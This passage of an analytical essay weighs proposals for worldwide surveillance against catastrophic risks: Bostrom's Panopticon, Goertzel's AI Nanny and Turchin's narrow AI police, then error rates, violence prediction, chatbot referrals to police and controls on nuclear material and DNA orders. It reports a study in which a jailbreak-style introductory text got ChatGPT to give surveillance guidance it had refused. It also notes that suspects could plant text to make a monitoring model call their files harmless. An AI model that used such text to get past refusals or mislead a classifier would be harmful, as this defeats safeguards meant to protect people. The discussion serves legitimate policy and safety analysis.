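In a note, he suggests that the public could do part of the work. The system would send an anonymised feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens, who would have a duty to watch it and vote on whether it needed investigating. If at least 10 per cent voted yes, the authorities would receive the identifiable version. With 82 million referrals a day, every person on Earth, including infants, would have to watch an average of one five-minute clip daily. Sharing the clips could also be dangerous, because a clip showing a simple way to destroy a city would reveal the method to 100 strangers.

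Another of Bostrom's variants would tag only a long list of "individuals of heightened concern". Tagging 1 per cent of the world's population would cost about $11.5 billion at $140 each. This is cheap because it leaves out plotters whom nobody suspects, the people for whom Bostrom thought universal surveillance might be necessary.

### How intelligent should it be?

The Panopticon leaves decisions to people, whereas Goertzel's AI Nanny would choose the actions it calculated would best achieve its goals. Goertzel explains why the Nanny should be more intelligent than people by imagining a critic who asks how it could recognise and stop a new technology cleverer than itself. He replies that the Nanny would be like a highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimpanzees. The supervisor doesn't need a list of forbidden projects, because he understands what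 the chimpanzees are making better than they do.

The analogy fails if the chimpanzees have a clever machine of their own, and Goertzel's argument for the Nanny's safety also depends on there being no rival machine. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power whatever their goals. Goertzel answered that this applies mainly to systems competing with others about as capable as themselves, and that the Nanny would have no such competitors unless somebody got past its defences and built one. So one failure of surveillance could make the Nanny both less effective and less safe. Competition is also probably not the only reason to seek power. A Nanny with a mandate to abolish disease and scarcity would have a use for more resources even without a rival.

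Muehlhauser and Salamon doubted that a safe Nanny would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. Goertzel believed that the difficulty depended on the design. He expected the first advanced AGI to have explicitly written goals, like OpenCog, the system he was developing, and he thought that turning such a machine into a Nanny would probably not be much of a problem. He conceded that the problem might be more serious for a system that closely imitated the human brain and whose internal workings its designers only weakly understood.

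Today's large language models don't imitate the brain closely, but they fit the second part of that description. Developers train them on enormous amounts of data instead of writing out their goals as a list, and researchers can explain only part of what happens inside them. If developers built a Nanny from this technology, Goertzel's reason for optimism would mostly disappear. That supports Muehlhauser and Salamon's view of how much of the problem remains, though it doesn't prove it.

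Turchin started from their objection. He used TRIZ, a Soviet method for solving engineering problems, to frame the AI safety problem as a contradiction in which AGI must both exist and not exist. TRIZ looks for a design that satisfies both demands, and he considered three. The AI might have no agency separate from humans, as when people use it to augment their own minds. It might be derived from a human mind copied into a computer, rather than artificial from the ground up. Or it might not be general, the option he chose for the AI police.

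Narrow systems have advantages here. A face-matching program has no plans of its own to conceal. Its owners can measure how often it goes wrong by testing it on faces they know, and if it fails they can switch it off without resistance. Goertzel could offer none of these assurances about the Nanny, and he admitted that it might misinterpret even its instruction to stay open to correction.

Turchin's historical example of a narrow machine is Alan Turing's electromechanical "bombe", which helped the Allies break the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War by automatically testing possible solutions. It did only this, yet Turchin credits it with giving the Allies informational domination over the Axis. But the codebreakers already knew what sort of machine had produced the messages and what a correct solution would look like, and someone looking for a new weapon may not have comparable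 information.

### Could a narrow system recognise something new?

A conventional classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it can recognise a dangerous activity only if someone can supply such examples and the activity looks different from harmless activities.

Easy nukes would be a favourable case, because the authorities as well as the public would already know the method, and it involves a visible arrangement of glass, metal and a battery. Engineers could film people assembling harmless imitations and train a classifier on the footage. This task is within the abilities of narrow AI, though the engineers might still finish too late, since Bostrom allows for a warning of only hours or days.

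Detecting someone making a pathogen is harder. A woman moving clear liquid between small tubes looks much the same whether she is making a vaccine or a virus, and more cameras wouldn't show what the tubes contain or what she intends to do with it. An officer with five minutes and no training in biology wouldn't do much better than the software. The system would have to combine the video with other evidence, such as her purchases, her notes and the DNA sequences she had ordered, and something would have to understand what they meant together.

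If nobody has yet thought of a danger, the software has no examples of it to learn from. The operators could have it flag anything unusual, but people often do unusual things, and inventors and artists do them as part of their work. Loosening the definition of suspicious behaviour soon raises the number of officers on duty from 850,000 to many millions, as the table above shows.

Forbidden AI research combines these difficulties. Like most office work, it consists largely of reading, typing and running programs. A reviewer would have to understand what the code was for and what it might lead to in order to tell it from permitted research. Turchin's comparison with smoke holds only if dangerous research produces detectable signs that harmless research doesn't. A very large project might produce them through its spending, recruitment or demand for computing power, but a small group with a new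 method might not.

In 2018, language models predicted the next word in a text, which looked like a narrow task. Developers then made them larger, trained them on more data and adapted them to follow instructions, until they could write software, summarise documents and answer questions in almost any field. An AI police that banned research on general intelligence but allowed narrow AI could have approved this work at every stage until the results were in public use.

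Turchin recognised a version of this dilemma, writing that a world government that failed to adopt more advanced AI might be unable to foresee new risks, while one that did adopt it would face a new level of control problems. His narrow system is therefore safest while the dangers stay familiar, and the case for replacing it with a more general system grows stronger as the people it watches become more inventive.

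### What general-purpose models have changed

Turchin's plan relied on his view that narrow AI was advancing at the time while AGI lagged behind. He thought this created a small window in which a group could use narrow AI to gain power before AGI arrived. People disagree about whether any current model counts as AGI, and the answer depends partly on the definition. But the leading language models can handle a wide range of tasks, so in that sense they are not narrow, and people have begun to use them for surveillance.

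Language models need little preparation for a new task. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) cites research showing that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, could be used to build text classifiers accurate enough for many practical purposes after only a few examples. This is a large advantage over software that needs thousands of labelled cases, because a surveillance system may have to start looking for a new danger within hours.

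Hussain also tested how readily a public chatbot would help somebody design or build a surveillance system. The study used the free web version of ChatGPT, without logging in, between March and May 2026. It included 55 direct requests in plain language, on topics such as camera networks, profiling individuals, inferring private characteristics and automating monitoring. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on 33 of them, or 60 per cent.

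ChatGPT's compliance varied by subject. It complied with six of the seven direct requests about physical infrastructure and all four that combined several kinds of surveillance, but only two of the seven about automated systems that would collect data, score people and trigger consequences with little human review. Eleven of the 55 requests concerned disinformation and censorship, which are not surveillance in the ordinary sense, and ChatGPT complied with four of them. Excluding those 11, it complied with 29 of 44, or 66 per cent.

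When a direct request failed, Hussain tried it again with a fixed introductory text of a kind people use to get around safeguards. Eight of the 22 failed requests then succeeded. Some of the eight might have succeeded on a second attempt without the added text, but the study didn't test this. In a separate set of 55 requests that used such techniques from the start, ChatGPT gave substantive guidance 40 times.

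These figures don't show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general, because Hussain developed the requests by trial and error to bring out a range of responses rather than taking them from real users. One person made the main judgements about whether an answer was substantive, though judgements by two language models matched between 84.5 and 95.5 per cent of them. OpenAI's website did not show which version of the model was answering, so the study can't be repeated exactly.

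More important for a worldwide system, the study measured how willing ChatGPT was to give advice and code, but didn't compare its answers with what a person could find through a web search. Hussain accepts that much of the information is probably available elsewhere and that a skilled surveillance engineer might not need the help. A state with little technical capacity could gain more, because the chatbot gathers scattered information and adapts it to the user's circumstances. That is a reasonable guess, but the study didn't test it. If it is right, general-purpose models make the Panopticon easier to build for governments that couldn't have designed one themselves.

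There is less evidence of AI carrying out surveillance than of AI helping to build surveillance systems. Hussain writes that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China. Their operators had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights demonstrations, and to analyse screenshots of protest announcements. Hussain also cites 2026 investigations reporting that Palantir's Maven Smart System, used by the US military, had incorporated a language model to search and summarise intelligence reports, though the extent of such uses remains unclear. In 2018, Turchin used a Palantir product to illustrate what a powerful narrow AI might look like.

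These cases concern text, images and records, so they don't show that a general-purpose model can follow what billions of people do with their hands, in live video, for 1.6 cents an hour. A cheaper and more likely arrangement would use simple classifiers to screen the video and a general-purpose model to examine whatever they flagged. If the classifiers flagged one five-minute clip of each person every 100 days, the general-purpose model would have to examine only about 18 minutes per person per year. It could also read the person's messages and purchase records alongside the video. In Zhang and colleagues' biology tests, language models often did better alone than the novices using them, so such a model might review laboratory work better than an officer who had never worked in a laboratory.

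### What is left of the safety case for narrowness?

In 2018, someone who wanted to build the AI police would have had to use narrow AI because nothing else was available. Now the builders would have to restrict themselves to narrow AI while better tools were for sale. They would be under pressure to drop that restriction, especially if the people they were watching could use general-purpose models to plan and disguise their work.

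Even if the model was general, its builders might try to keep its job narrow. They could let it read one case at a time, with no memory of earlier cases and no connection to other systems, and allow it only to recommend that an officer look more closely. This would be far safer than Goertzel's Nanny, which has robots and factories. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection is much weaker against a system that can only flag cases for review.

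But the safety would then come from the restrictions rather than the machine's lack of ability, and somebody would have to maintain them. Officers would be tempted to remove them one at a time, because a reviewer with no memory could not connect a purchase in March with a laboratory rented in June, and a reviewer that had to wait for an officer could not respond in seconds. Removing either restriction would make the system better at catching plotters but also more like an agent.

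A general-purpose model also has a weakness that a face-matching program lacks. Because it responds to instructions in ordinary language, people can change its behaviour through their choice of words, as Hussain's introductory text may have done. A surveillance system would read messages and documents written by the people under suspicion, and some of those people would include text designed to make the model classify their files as harmless. Hussain didn't study this kind of attack, but anyone relying on such a model to find a single determined plotter would have to defend against it.

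Turchin's AI police are meant to stop the development of dangerous general AI, but they would work best with a general AI of their own. Its developers would need an exemption from the ban, powerful computers and permission to keep improving the model, since people evading detection would be improving their methods too. Turchin feared a blind spot at the centre of the system and suggested that a decentralised network or universal transparency might avoid it. If the police ran their own advanced AI laboratory, that blind spot would contain the kind of research they were supposed to prevent.

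## Could it tell dangerous people from harmless ones?

A surveillance system can miss a plotter or flag somebody harmless. The false positive rate is the share of harmless people it wrongly flags. Since nearly everyone under surveillance is harmless, even a very low rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

How often the system makes either mistake depends on what its owners use it for. They might use it to match a face to a known person, to recognise that someone is preparing to act, or to predict what someone intends. These are different tasks, and a system's success at matching faces is little evidence that it can predict intent.

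Face recognition software turns a photograph into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares it with the templates of people already on file. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software reports a match if the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator. Engineers can check the results against known answers because the person in the picture either is or isn't the person on file.

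Recognising preparation is harder to test, because harmless work can look much the same. Testers can stage some dangerous activities and count how many the software spots, but the number of false alarms depends on how many people with similar-looking harmless work, such as gardeners, chemists and electricians, they include in the test.

Software has much less to measure when it predicts intent than when it matches faces. A perfect face-matching program could name everyone on Earth without showing its operators which of them was planning an attack. Software that predicts intent compares someone's messages, contacts or police record with those of people who later did harm. Turchin's AI police would rely on predictions of this kind, like those used in New Orleans. But the person hasn't done the harm yet and may change his mind. There are also almost no past cases of mass destruction to learn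 from.

### How accurate is face recognition?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face recognition software. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* distinguishes two errors in a database search: a false positive, which matches someone who isn't in the database to someone who is, and a miss, which fails to find a person who is there. Raising the score required for a match reduces false positives but increases misses. Searching a database is harder than checking a traveller against his own passport, because the software has to give a low score to every other person on file.

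The best programs make few errors on good photographs. According to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 per cent of the people on file when set to wrongly match one in 1,000 of those who were not. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most scenarios of NIST's latest test, including a search of 12 million identities. It also claimed to have cut its errors in matching visa and border photographs by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry. These are the company's own claims, and a percentage reduction doesn't show how many errors remain.

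A false positive rate of one in 1,000 is convenient for comparing vendors but far too high for a worldwide search. At that rate, cameras that checked each of 8.2 billion people against a watch list once would produce about 8.2 million false matches. Police forces that scan crowds therefore use much stricter thresholds.

London's Metropolitan Police, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list, reported scanning just over 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. The system produced about 2,000 alerts, of which ten were false. The force could not count the wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory had estimated how often the system misses people by sending volunteers past the cameras. The system recognised 89 per cent of them at the setting the laboratory recommended.

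Ten errors in 3 million is impressive, but the high share of correct alerts also depended on how common wanted people were among the passers-by. About one passer-by in 1,500 was on the watch list and set off a correct alert. If only one in a million had been wanted, the same software scanning the same number of faces would have produced about three correct alerts and ten false ones.

Error rates also differ between groups of people. NIST searched for visa-style photographs in a database of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings. In one example, false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. In another, they were about 19 times as common for West African women. In a third, the difference stayed within a factor of three. NIST warns that these figures do not carry over to other databases, partly because a group with more people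 on file offers more chances of a false match. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the database held only 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, and fewer than half as many West African women.

Better cameras would not eliminate false positives. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes them mainly to anatomical similarity between faces, which causes errors even in pristine photographs. Choosing better software might help more, since NIST (2019) found that the algorithms with the most even error rates across demographic groups were also among the most accurate.

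A human check doesn't always catch the mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, even though video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Nobody knows how many searches were run in total, so we can't calculate an error rate from these cases. But they show that officers may trust a match over evidence they already have, which matters for any system that relies on people to correct its software.

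### One person in a million

Even a system that recognised preparation or intent as accurately as the best software recognises faces would have trouble with rarity. The share of flagged people who are truly dangerous is given by a standard formula:

share = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the proportion of dangerous people in the population, *d* is the detection rate (the share of dangerous people the system flags) and *f* is the false positive rate.

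If one person in a million is dangerous, there are 8,200 dangerous people worldwide. Bostrom thinks the apocalyptic residual is plausibly larger than one in a million. A system that detects 99 per cent of the 8,200 flags 8,118 and misses 82. If its false positive rate is 0.1 per cent, it also flags about 8.2 million harmless people, roughly 1,000 for each dangerous one.

This is not a useless result. A flagged person is about 1,000 times as likely to be dangerous as someone picked at random, so the police have far fewer people to investigate. But if they arrested everyone the system flagged, they would be wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. Perfect detection would hardly help, since it would add 82 plotters to a list of 8.2 million. The false positive rate makes nearly all the difference:

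| False positive rate | Harmless people flagged | Harmless people per dangerous person flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82 million | 10,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | 1,010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | 101 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | 1 |

The table also assumes that everyone willing to carry out an attack is able to. If only one in a hundred is, the world would be safer, but the screening would be much less accurate because every ratio in the last column would be a hundred times worse.

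These figures are for a single check, but the High-tech Panopticon would judge people continuously. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless person in 10,000 each day, and each day's errors are independent. The chance that a harmless person gets through a year without a false alarm is 0.9999^365, or 96.4 per cent. About 3.6 per cent of people, nearly 300 million, would be wrongly flagged at least once a year. To limit that to one person in 10,000 per year, the daily false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 3.65 million.

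In practice the errors would not be independent. A man who keeps bees, mixes his own fertiliser and works at night might set off the system every week, while most of his neighbours never did. Fewer people would come under suspicion than if the errors were independent, but the same people would face it repeatedly. The operators could tell the system to ignore him, but it would then miss him if he did start making a bomb.

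### Does checking in stages solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to treat a flag as a reason to check further. Medical screening works this way. Everyone gets a cheap test, and those who test positive get a better one. In the Panopticon, the officers and inspectors would do the later checks.

In theory, screening in stages works well. Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It would cut the number of harmless people under suspicion from 8.2 million to about 8,200 and keep 8,037 of the plotters, so roughly half of the remaining suspects would be dangerous. A third check would leave about eight harmless people and 7,956 plotters.

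This calculation is weak because it assumes that the checks make independent errors. If the software flags a woman because she handles laboratory equipment at home, an officer who watches the same video will see the same equipment, and her purchases will look suspicious because they include it. If the second check wrongly confirmed one in five of the harmless people flagged by the first, rather than one in 1,000, it would leave 1.64 million of them, or about 200 for each plotter. A later check helps only if it adds evidence that can distinguish an innocent explanation from a guilty one, such as a laboratory test of what the equipment contains. Inspectors would have to enter a great many homes to get that evidence.

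Each stage also misses some plotters. Three checks that each detect 99 per cent would miss 244 of the 8,200, and three that each detect 80 per cent would miss about half. Ordinary policing can tolerate such misses, but 244 is far too many if a single plotter could cause a catastrophe.

Nobody could confirm the 99 per cent figure in advance either. To be 95 per cent confident that a system misses no more than one plotter in 100, its designers would have to test it on about 300 real plotters and see it catch every one. They would have no such people to test it on, so they would have to use actors, whose behaviour would reflect what the designers already expected a plotter to do.

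False positives would be hard to count as well. If officers question a man and he then does nothing, he may have been harmless all along, or the visit may have frightened him off. The organisation running the system would have an interest in believing the second explanation.

### Can anyone predict who will be violent?

There is a long record of predicting ordinary violence, which is far more common than attempts to end civilisation. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) reviewed the questionnaires and scoring systems that courts and clinics use to judge how dangerous someone is, pooling results from 73 samples covering nearly 25,000 people. About a quarter of these people went on to offend over roughly four years. A median of 41 per cent of those rated high risk by the tools for predicting violence later committed a violent offence. These tools were better at identifying people who were safe,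 since a median of 91 per cent of those rated low risk committed no violent offence.

A high rating raises the estimated chance that someone will offend from about 24 per cent to 41 per cent, which roughly doubles the odds. This is only a rough estimate, because the samples behind the two percentages are not quite the same. A doctor deciding whether to discharge a patient may find such a rating helpful. But if the same evidence doubled the odds for someone who started at one in a million, his chance of being dangerous would still be only about two in a million.

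In 2013, Chicago's police listed 426 people as being at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence, using arrest records that linked them to homicide victims. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared them with similar people who were not on the list. Those on it were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. The researchers suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. If so, being on the list raised a person's chance of arrest, and anyone who judged the list by later arrests would have overestimated its accuracy.

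Neither result rules out better prediction with more data. Modern software could read years of messages, where the older tools used a few dozen questions, and a direct statement of intent is much stronger evidence than a criminal record. But to raise the odds that someone is dangerous from one in a million to about one in 100, evidence has to be 10,000 times as common among dangerous people as among harmless ones. Evidence about personality or opinions almost certainly can't meet that standard. Evidence of an act sometimes can, because hardly anyone keeps a lethal virus at home without a sinister purpose.

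### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia, and then herself. She shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then a teaching assistant and five children at a school. According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI's abuse detection had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". The company considered telling the police, decided the case did not meet its threshold, and banned the account.

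The early stages of screening had worked in that case. Citing anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal, Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that an automated system flagged the shooter's descriptions of gun violence, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, as some of them wanted to. OpenAI's rule for calling the police required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company said it had found no credible or imminent planning.

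A rule like this is meant to limit false alarms. OpenAI said it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress of involving the police unnecessarily, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. The rule works best on people who spell out their plans. In a letter to Canada's AI minister after the shooting, OpenAI wrote that it had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account to the police.

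It is easy to design a rule that catches a person you already know about, but the rule's value depends on how many other people it catches, and one case can't show that. Suppose 20,000 users a year write comparably alarming things about guns, and one of them later kills somebody. A rule that reported all 20,000 would be wrong about 19,999 of them. If only 50 users wrote such things, reporting them all would look like an obvious precaution. OpenAI could estimate the real number. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that the minister asked the company to review the past year's flagged messages again, and that Sam Altman, its chief executive, told him reassessments were under way. Published results would show how many more people the new threshold catches.

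The public figures so far are of little use for answering this question. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for that number. OpenAI could be reporting nearly every serious case or hardly any, and the total doesn't show how often the police found a real plan. The company will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. Error rates can be calculated only if the reports include the number of accounts reviewed and what happened after each referral.

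It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A report from OpenAI in June 2025, eight months before the attack, would have given them another reason to act. It might have been the decisive one, or it might have led only to another visit. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia is suing the company in California for failing to warn the police. If the case reaches trial, the court may have to consider what the police would have done with a warning.

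Other referrals have come before any violence. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described to ChatGPT how he would kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, which cites the German newspaper Bild. A court gave him eight years' probation, banned him from contacting her or owning a gun, and ordered him to wear an electronic tag for two years. He had a named target and had discussed her habits and the places she liked, so his messages were the sort that a strict threshold is designed to catch.

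A case in Florida is harder to classify as a correct detection or a false positive. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports that safety systems at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, flagged an entry a woman had written. A human reviewer judged it a credible threat and told the police, who detained her at home without incident. She faces a charge of making a written threat. Even a conviction would establish only that she made the threat, not that she would have carried it out.

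These companies mostly set their own thresholds for reporting users. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC points out that proposals to restrict access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour. Without a rule, companies are likely to react to whichever mistake harmed them most recently. They would report more people after a shooting and a lawsuit, and might report fewer after a well-publicised police raid on an innocent user.

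### What happens when people hide?

The error rates so far hold only if people don't change their behaviour in response to the surveillance, and some would. After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, she opened a second one, which the company discovered only later, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. This took no special skill. Anyone who knows that a company reviews conversations can also say less, switch to another company's chatbot, or run a freely available model on a private computer.

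The Panopticon would close some of these routes, since its cameras would record the screen whichever chatbot the person used. But the people it is most important to catch would have the most reason to study its weaknesses. Suppose it detects 99 per cent of careless plotters but only 20 per cent of careful ones, and one plotter in ten is careful. It would miss about 730 of the 8,200, rather than the 82 it would miss if it detected 99 per cent of all plotters. Nine in ten of those missed would be careful people, who are probably also the most capable.

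The system's operators might not notice if it missed careful plotters. They would learn from the plotters they caught, who would mostly be careless, and make the software better at finding similar people. Keeping the detection methods secret would make evasion harder, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the error rates and leave innocent people unable to explain what had made them look suspicious.

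Plotters could also hide among false alarms. If many harmless people imitated suspicious behaviour for fun or for political reasons, the false positive rate would rise even if the software had no faults. At an error rate of one in 10,000, the system would flag about 800,000 harmless people worldwide. A million pranksters, or about one person in 8,000, would more than double that number.

### Locking people up on a probability

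The harm from a false alarm depends on what the authorities do next, which could range from the nuisance of questioning over an audio link to the much worse outcome of imprisonment. Bostrom writes that states without a fully universal monitoring system might try extreme measures such as preemptively incarcerating anyone who, according to "some set of unreliable indicators", had a greater than 1 per cent probability of attempting to destroy a city, or worse.

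In the easy nukes scenario, he expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, a terrified public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, though he does not recommend the policy. The ratio roughly matches his threshold, since if each detainee had exactly a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter, about 99 of every 100 would be innocent.

If one person in a million is dangerous and the system detects 99 per cent of them, imprisoning only a hundred innocent people for each dangerous one requires a false positive rate of about one in 10,000. This is the third row of the table above, and it means imprisoning some 820,000 innocent people. Only extraordinarily good indicators could come close to that rate. Bostrom's "unreliable indicators" are unreliable only in the sense that most of the people they point to are innocent. If they were unreliable in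 the ordinary sense, like the tools that double the odds of violence, almost nobody would reach the 1 per cent threshold unless the authorities overestimated the probabilities.

The argument for detention is that each plotter could kill a million people, so jailing a hundred innocent people to stop one plotter would save far more lives than it damages. It would also be hard to justify to the residents of the next city letting them die to preserve due process. This argument is strong in the scenario Bostrom describes, where cities have already burned and everybody knows how the bombs work. It is much weaker before any attack, when nobody knows how many people are both willing and able to carry one out. If there is only one such person worldwide, the same screening would put 820,000 people in jail to catch that person, with a 1 per cent chance of missing them.

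Detention would also have to last as long as the danger did. If the authorities repeated the screening daily, with independent errors at the same rate, they would detain nearly 300 million innocent people within a year. The burden could also fall very unevenly. If a minority making up a tenth of the population had ten times the false positive rate of everyone else, its members would make up more than half of the innocent people detained.

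Some of the 820,000 innocent detainees would come out angry. Ćirković's worry that surveillance creates the enemies it is looking for applies more strongly to wrongful imprisonment. If one in a hundred of these detainees came to want to destroy the society that had jailed them, they would replace all the plotters whom the first round of arrests had removed. The one in a hundred is a guess, and most people who suffer an injustice never become violent. But when a policy jails a hundred innocent people for each plotter it catches, even a small effect of this kind would undermine it.

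In a note, Bostrom suggests a milder version that would only bar weak suspects from getting the equipment and materials needed for an attack. For most people, being unable to buy a DNA synthesiser is a far smaller loss than going to prison, so the authorities could tolerate many more false positives. This would do little against attacks that need only common materials such as glass and batteries. OpenAI has gone further with teenagers who use ChatGPT. Engadget reports that it is restricting practical information about weapons for all of them, even when there is no sign of violent intent. Restricting the whole group avoids having to work out which members are dangerous.

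## Would it be enough to monitor materials, laboratories and computing power?

A rule about what people may buy or own doesn't require anyone to predict who means harm. An inspector who counts canisters of plutonium may get the number wrong, but someone else can count them again. The title of a blog post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, *Surveil things, not people* (2018), sums up the general idea. He starts from a premise as alarming as Bostrom's, that one day anyone free to spend an equal share of the world's resources might easily be able to destroy the world. This year's world output, divided equally, is about $15,400 per person, so on that premise an ordinary buyer could afford the means to do it. He thinks society would have to change significantly to cope with this danger.

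Taken literally, the principle in his title would limit monitoring to objects. An authority would list the things that can do enormous damage and monitor them wherever they were and whoever owned them. The owner of a listed machine could still use it, but only under observation. Away from the machine, she could talk, write, cook or mend a radio with no camera on her, and the authority would not need to know her opinions or who her friends were.

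Monitoring a list of objects is much better than the Panopticon only if the list is short. If it included laptops and kitchen equipment, monitoring the objects would amount to monitoring people. But the list must also cover enough that people can't use unlisted objects to build the listed ones or to do the same damage without them.

### Why objects are easier to watch

A plotter usually needs several things, such as a sample, a machine and a supply of chemicals, and an authority that controls any one of them can stop him. If he needs three controlled inputs and each check independently catches 70 per cent of plotters, only 2.7 per cent get through. The Panopticon, by contrast, stops him only if every step from the sensor to the police succeeds. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the narrower approach, since a plotter clever enough to pass one check is probably better than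 average at passing the others.

In his own paper, Bostrom suggests several measures of this kind for biology. Laboratories would run background checks on staff in certain posts and monitor scientists at work. Governments would discourage amateur genetic engineering, for example by requiring licences. Suppliers would check their customers more carefully, and the authorities would keep better track of important materials and equipment. Bostrom would also prefer to have a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order than to let anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine.

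The line between monitoring things and monitoring people isn't sharp, since some of these measures involve both. But they involve monitoring far fewer people than global surveillance would, and only at work. Suppose a million people worldwide work in the relevant laboratories. A check that wrongly flags one harmless person in 1,000 would flag 1,000 of them, few enough for investigators to look into properly. If everyone on Earth had to pass the same check, it would flag 8.2 million.

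Bostrom considers monitoring materials, laboratories and computing power a sensible place to start, but warns that it covers only some of the possible dangers and may protect against those only for a time. Nuclear material, synthetic DNA and AI chips illustrate how much protection this monitoring can provide.

### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear material for longer than anyone has screened DNA orders or counted AI chips. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the agency inspect their civilian nuclear industry. Each plant declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras in storage areas, and compare what they find with the declarations.

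The agency's standard measure is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. If that much disappears in a form that could go almost directly into a weapon, inspectors aim to notice within about a month.

Even plutonium is hard to account for in a large plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore can't rely on weighing alone and also need seals and cameras. Still, the cameras point at tanks and storerooms rather than people, and inspections as a whole cost less than a thousandth of the $1.15 trillion a year that monitoring everyone would cost at Bostrom's price.

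The system is weakest against governments. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared while Iraq ran a secret programme elsewhere. The agency responded with a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accept it. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation, and the agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade. Inspectors can report that material is missing, but they cannot force a government to show it to them.

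The record against individuals is much better. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but Bostrom notes that no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. IAEA inspections only partly explain this, because they are meant to catch governments, and each government is responsible for guarding its own material against theft. The greatest protection is still that the material is hard to make, and safeguards work by tracking material that was already scarce.

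### DNA orders

Laboratories have long bought synthetic DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back. The order is a natural checkpoint because the company sees both the sequence and the customer. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes the procedure from the point of view of an executive at one of these companies. The supplier compares each order with databases of sequences associated with pathogens, toxins and other hazards. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

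This arrangement handles false alarms better than a camera could. A vaccine researcher may have good reasons for ordering part of a dangerous virus, and the supplier can ask her employer to confirm them. The employer's answer is evidence independent of the sequence that set off the alarm. A false alarm usually only delays the delivery.

Until recently, US suppliers screened orders voluntarily. Many belong to an industry consortium with a common protocol, which Gammack calls useful but "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may take customers from one that doesn't. Gammack wants Congress to require screening. This is an unusual request from a company, though companies that already pay for screening would also benefit if their competitors had to.

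On 5 November 2026 the US government took a partial step towards monitoring materials by issuing new rules on synthetic DNA. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by the journal *Science*. The suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen their orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so all of them should apply by October 2027.

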